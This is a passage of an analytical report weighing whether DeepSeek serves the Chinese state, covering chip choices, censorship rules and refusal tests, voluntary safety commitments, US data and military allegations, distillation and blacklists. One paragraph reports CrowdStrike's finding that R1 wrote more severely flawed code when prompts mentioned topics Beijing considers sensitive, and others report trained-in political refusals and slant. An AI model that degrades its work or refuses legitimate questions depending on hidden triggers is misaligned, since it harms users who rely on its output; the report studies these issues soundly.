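The dispute over Huawei's Ascend processors comes closest to testing DeepSeek's independence, which the ownership records could not do, because the lab's technical interests conflicted with the state's industrial aims. In August 2025, the Financial Times cited unnamed people as saying that after R1's success the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference, which means running a finished model.

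Training is harder for a new chip to handle than inference. Thousands of processors have to work together for weeks, and a fault in the chips, the links between them or the software can ruin the run. Inference needs fewer processors at a time and a failure does less damage, so Huawei's hardware could be good enough for inference but not for training.

The newspaper treated the failed training as the main reason R2 was late. A month earlier, Singer and Sheehan had suggested that the delay might come from a shortage of advanced chips under American export controls. Both could have contributed, but only the first explanation would mean that Chinese officials delayed DeepSeek by several months.

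If the Financial Times account is right, the encouragement was real pressure, and DeepSeek spent valuable time trying to comply. But the lab went back to the American supplier when the Chinese product failed, with no reported punishment. This suggests that the order had limited force, since DeepSeek could drop it for technical reasons.

 The episode is the best evidence so far that DeepSeek's managers still make the final technical decisions.

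Officials have also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. According to Information Age, Donald Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 because "they want to develop their own". Trump is not a neutral source on Chinese policy, but his remark is consistent with the earlier report. These demands applied to large buyers generally, not to DeepSeek in particular.

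DeepSeek's adaptation of its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026 is harder to interpret than the R2 episode. Officials may have ordered it, but DeepSeek may also have been unable to get enough Nvidia chips or have wanted Chinese customers with Huawei servers to use its models. DeepSeek's later plans to buy more Nvidia servers make it less likely that officials ordered the adaptation.

Shortage and business interest explain most of what DeepSeek did with V4, but official pressure probably explains why it tried to train R2 on Ascend so early. Liang's own account might have helped explain these choices, but the posts about his investor meeting, described by China Money Network (2026), are unverified and a weak source.

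### What chatbots may say

The content rules are public and apply to the whole industry. In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan found many of the scholars' suggestions in the final version, issued that July. So the labs had some influence over the rules, but not over their core political requirements.

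The final measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or harms national unity. Services that could shape public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard for applying these rules, developers keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. CAC teams also audit the answers to political questions. The regulator registered 238 services in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

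Outside tests show how these requirements affect the models' answers. In January 2025, Promptfoo, an American company that makes software for testing AI models, gave DeepSeek's R1 1,360 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects. The model refused about 85% of them, often with a stock patriotic reply. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to several companies' models. DeepSeek's refused 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, and OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3%. DeepSeek's rates in the two studies differ mostly because the testers chose different questions, so refusal rates from different studies can't be compared.

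Some of the censorship happens outside the model. Wired found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's own app could start answering a sensitive question and then erase the answer, because a separate filter checked the output. People who ran the downloaded weights on other machines avoided that filter, but the model still refused some questions or repeated the official line because DeepSeek had trained it to. Users can also change the weights. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics and released a version that answers questions about them.

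The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It ran downloaded weights on its own servers, so the app's filter couldn't affect the results. CAISI found that the models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This is good evidence that the slant is in the weights, but without other Chinese models for comparison, it can't show whether DeepSeek is more loyal than other Chinese labs. CAISI later provided some comparison by evaluating Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. That pattern makes sense for a company concerned mainly with its domestic regulator.

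A private lab and a state instrument would both censor a public chatbot in China, because neither could lawfully run one otherwise, so the ratio in the odds formula is close to 1. The measures don't cover weights that people download abroad, so censoring those goes beyond what the law requires. But a lab needs no political motive to release the same weights it uses in its Chinese app, since training a second, uncensored version costs money and would risk trouble with Chinese authorities. Censorship well beyond that of Baidu or Moonshot on the same questions would be stronger evidence of state control, but Pan and Xu's figures show only a small difference.

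The regulator has reportedly investigated the labs too. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. This looks more like a regulator dealing with companies whose conduct it doesn't control day to day than a state investigating one of its own agencies.

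### The safety commitments of December 2024

Officials have asked much less of the labs on the dangers of advanced AI itself. In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) published voluntary safety commitments. Sixteen companies signed according to Singer and Sheehan, or seventeen according to other accounts. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu.

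The AIIA is nominally an industry body, but it has close ties to the state. Its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and government departments guided its founding in 2017. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their systems can and can't do, and support safety research.

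Singer and Sheehan see substantial similarities between the Chinese commitments and those that companies from around the world, including Zhipu, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In Seoul, companies also agreed to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The Chinese text has no equivalent, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

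A state-run secretariat organised the commitments, their substance came largely from an international document, and the companies accepted terms that were easy to meet. How much the labs changed the wording is not public. OpenAI, Google and others signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and few people concluded from this that they worked for the American government. DeepSeek's signature is no better reason to conclude that it works for the Chinese government.

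Singer and Sheehan think that until 2025, Chinese labs were fairly free to set their own policies on frontier safety. They expect companies to be more hesitant now to depart from norms that the Party has only hinted at. If that happens, a lab could change its safety policy to suit officials who never asked it to, and reporters would find no order.

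## US claims that the labs serve the Chinese state

American officials and lawmakers argue that Beijing could put pressure on DeepSeek. Since 2025 they have also alleged that the lab already passes Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, helps China's military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA), and copies American models with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some of these claims started from a sound technical finding but became exaggerated as they were repeated.

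### User data and China Mobile

In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee's first charge was that DeepSeek spies on users by collecting their chat histories, device details and typing patterns through its app and sending them to China. DeepSeek discloses this data collection and transfer in its privacy policy.

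The committee also linked DeepSeek to China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company that later invested in it. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, had found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that neither Feroot nor the academics who checked its work saw any data reach China Mobile when they logged in from North America, though they couldn't rule it out for other users. The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", but a few paragraphs later it called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee went further and accused DeepSeek of "covertly" funnelling data to the Chinese Communist Party. It had not shown that any data reached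 the Party, and the transfer of data to China was not covert, because DeepSeek's privacy policy discloses it.

South Korea's privacy regulator learned more because it could question the company. In April 2025 it announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts that month, and the regulator asked it to delete those it had already sent. This was a breach of privacy, but Volcano Engine was a commercial supplier, and the regulator did not report any transfer to a government office.

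European regulators focused on whether the data transfers were lawful. Italy's regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because DeepSeek hadn't shown that Germans' data would be protected to European standards in China. Ireland had fined TikTok, then a ByteDance company, 530 million euros in May, partly for the same failing. Any Chinese company that stores Europeans' data in China has this problem, so the decisions are weak evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

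China's Foreign Ministry responded to the early foreign bans by saying that Beijing never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. This does not rule out requests that are legal under Chinese law, and the intelligence law permits many.

In the same report, the House committee concluded that Liang "maintains effective control" of DeepSeek. Its evidence of state ties was much weaker. It cited DeepSeek's location in a subsidised innovation corridor in Hangzhou, a former teacher of Liang's whose research covered drone swarms, and links to hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research centre. A successful AI company in Hangzhou would find it hard to avoid connections like these.

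### The army and the police

The most serious allegation came from an unnamed senior State Department official, who told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so (Taipei Times, 2025). The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the models. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, and that procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times.

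Reuters could not verify the procurement data. DeepSeek didn't answer questions about its privacy practices, and two Chinese ministries didn't respond to a request for comment. The published interview gives no contract, date or institute for the alleged services.

The figure of 150 is hard to interpret because the official's total doesn't separate use of DeepSeek's models from help by the company. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so an army hospital can run them on its own servers without the company ever finding out. A contractor can also build a product with them and sell it to the hospital. In either case, the tender would mention DeepSeek as a component, much as it might mention Linux. If the company were helping, DeepSeek would be the supplier, or its engineers would adapt the model for the customer.

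Published studies have the same limitation. In an October 2025 study for the Jamestown Foundation, Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau examined military and police use of DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on China (2026) relied on their work when it wrote to the US commerce secretary that military hospitals and defence mobilisation units had begun using the models, that the PLA was testing them for command and intelligence work, and that police forces were building them into surveillance systems. Reuters ran its own search in October 2025 and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The PLA may well have preferred DeepSeek, as much of China did that year.

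The letter also claims that procurement records "confirm DeepSeek is a CCP-aligned AI company". The records show only that the army and police wanted its models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at PLA institutes had built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama model, and nobody concluded that Meta was aligned with the Party. Meta objected to the use, and DeepSeek has not publicly done the same, but a Chinese company that publicly told the army to stop using its software would be taking an extraordinary risk.

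The committee also argues more broadly that no Chinese firm can be purely civilian, because under "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of moving technology between companies and the armed forces, the PLA can benefit from anything a private lab makes. The committee concedes in the letter that when Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek, "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor." It treats this as a sign of how well fusion hides military work, though it could also mean that DeepSeek wasn't a military contractor.

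The State Department official's claim that DeepSeek helped the Chinese state beyond releasing open weights would, if true, matter more than any of the tenders. Officials see intelligence they can't publish, so the claim deserves some weight. But the official didn't name an institute, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek had a paid contract or only answered a technical question, as it would for any user.

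The official also alleged that DeepSeek had used shell companies in South-East Asia to seek chips that American rules keep out of China, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. If true, this would be evidence of lawbreaking but not of state control, since a private lab short of chips has much the same motive to smuggle them as a state-owned one.

### Distillation and "awareness"

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation the core of how these companies develop models. They also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6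 million figure for training costs excluded the cost of the data it had obtained this way.

There is more evidence for this allegation than for the one about the army. OpenAI told the House committee in 2025 that its review had found DeepSeek employees using its models to grade answers and prepare training data, and extracting reasoning from them. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Caixin Global. Both companies can see their own traffic, but outsiders can't check it.

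The agencies' only claim about the state's role was that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed by it.

Chinese officials' awareness is very weak evidence that the state controls the labs. Newspapers around the world had reported OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek since January 2025, so officials would very likely have known by 2026 whether the labs were private firms or branches of a ministry. The six companies also have very different owners, and a shared commercial motive would explain their behaviour, because learning from a stronger model is cheaper than developing everything independently. A secret instruction could explain it too, but the agencies didn't allege one.

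China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese labs. Earlier that summer, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry had also denied accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 and argued that everyone does the same. That argument makes the denial less convincing. The ministry did not address whether the government knew in either statement.

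Beijing's threat of countermeasures is some evidence that it treats the labs as national champions, since it is offering to protect them. But the offer covers all six labs, and governments often defend exporters they don't run against foreign sanctions.

American industry is divided as well. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Caixin Global reports that the signatories asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and suggested that this was why American labs had lobbied instead of suing.

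### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has made the boldest claim about control. In a March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, it called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared it with Huawei. High-Flyer was funding the lab at the time, and no state body is known to have held a share. "State-subsidized" might be barely defensible if it covers the tax break commonly given to high-tech companies. OpenAI based "state-controlled" on what the Party could compel DeepSeek to do, an argument that would apply to any company in China.

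Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful in a January 2025 essay defending export controls. He described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers" and did not call them adversaries, but he thought they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". His argument for keeping advanced chips out of China applies even if DeepSeek is a private company, because he worries about what the Chinese state could do with powerful AI, whoever builds it.

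In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters in China or other countries it doesn't serve. The rule is based on where the owners have their headquarters, so it would exclude a start-up in Singapore with a private Chinese parent even if no official had ever contacted either company.

Both firms have a commercial interest in these arguments. They charge for access to closed models and compete with Chinese models that people can download for free. Rules that keep chips from Chinese labs, or Chinese models out of American offices, would help them. Anthropic also loses customers because of its sales rule, so self-interest can't explain everything. Their technical evidence on distillation deserves to be taken seriously, but the firms can only tell from their records who queried a model, not who in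 Beijing, if anyone, asked for it.

### Running the weights at home

The claim about user data is weaker when developers use open weights. The weights are only numbers, so a company can run them on its own machines without sending prompts anywhere else. Perplexity's chief executive made this point in January 2025, when his company offered R1 from servers in the United States and Europe and told users that none of their data would go to China.

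The argument doesn't apply to people who use DeepSeek's own app, which is the easiest way to try the model, or to anything DeepSeek trained into the weights. The political slant found in the earlier tests remains when the model is downloaded, and less obvious faults may too. In 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1 on its own computers and asked it to write code. The House committee's letter quotes CrowdStrike's main result, that mentioning subjects Beijing considers sensitive raised the chance of severe security flaws by "up to 50%".

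That figure is a relative increase. R1 wrote seriously flawed code about 19% of the time without such a mention, and about 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike couldn't establish the cause, but thought a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules was more likely than deliberate sabotage. A user who has the weights can run this kind of test, which is impossible with a closed model on someone else's server, but a fault that appears only in rare circumstances is hard to find.

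### Blacklists and bills

US measures against the labs rest on quite different grounds.

| Measure | Whom it affects | What the test turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, January 2025 | Zhipu | Military links |
| Entity List, approved in 2025 but unpublished | DeepSeek | Unknown |
| Section 1260H list, June 2026 | Alibaba, Baidu | "Affiliation" with state bodies |
| Section 1260H list, June 2026 | Tencent | "Affiliation" with the PLA |
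| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | DeepSeek and High-Flyer, by name, among others | The developer's identity or country |
| Proposed ban on federal purchases | All Chinese models | Being based in China |

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which means the company can receive American goods and technology only under licence. Commerce said in one sentence that Zhipu was advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, and published no evidence. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading Zhipu's models.

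An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the same list in 2025, but Commerce never published the entry, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (June 2026). More than 100 other companies were also approved but not listed. Reuters' sources said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that Commerce made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026, after averaging a round every 35 days from 2018 to 2024. DeepSeek's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that Washington has cleared it.

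The approval isn't strong evidence against DeepSeek either, because the committee's reasons are secret and risk alone can meet the test. In November 2026, Commerce listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. It did not claim that any had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. None of the seven was a Chinese AI lab.

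Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to the Reuters story by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). He had said much the same about the Section 1260H list eight days earlier. He did not discuss any work DeepSeek may do for the army.

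In Congress, the broadest proposals would restrict AI models by country of origin. *DeepSeek Unmasked* recommended a ban on federal purchases of all Chinese models, and in June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to bar AI made in China and three other countries from federal agencies. A narrower bill would have banned only DeepSeek from government devices. Neither bill had passed on its own when Congress adopted the defence authorisation act in December 2025. That act required the Pentagon to exclude DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's AI from its systems. In its January 2026 letter, the House committee was still asking the Commerce Department for rules on American industry's use of Chinese models.

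The Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies", comes closest to a test of state control. According to lawyers at Cleary, it covers entities that the Chinese government or its military bodies own or control, as well as contributors to military-civil fusion. A company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon published a short reason for each entry that remained on the list, and that it had done so only once before, in a version it withdrew in February.

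The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two reasons for designating Alibaba: it is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies, and it contributes to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the industry ministry. The notice gives the same two reasons for Baidu and one for Tencent, an indirect affiliation with the PLA. It doesn't describe the affiliations or say how close they are. An industry ministry has dealings with most large technology companies, so the second reason could apply to nearly all of them.

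DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and ByteDance are not on the Pentagon's list. But DeepSeek's investors now include four companies that are: Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. SASAC controls the two telecoms companies. If an indirect affiliation with SASAC is enough, DeepSeek might qualify the next time the Pentagon updates the list, even though Liang still controls the votes.

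The list used to do little more than damage a company's reputation. Congress has since attached restrictions to it, including one that denies Pentagon contracts to companies whose lobbyists also work for listed firms (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). Alibaba sued in June 2026, arguing that its designation had "no basis in fact or law" (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, 2026). On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose granted a preliminary injunction against the lobbying restriction (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, 2026), but did not rule on whether Alibaba belongs on the list. If the court takes up that question, the Pentagon will have to defend its definition of "affiliated".
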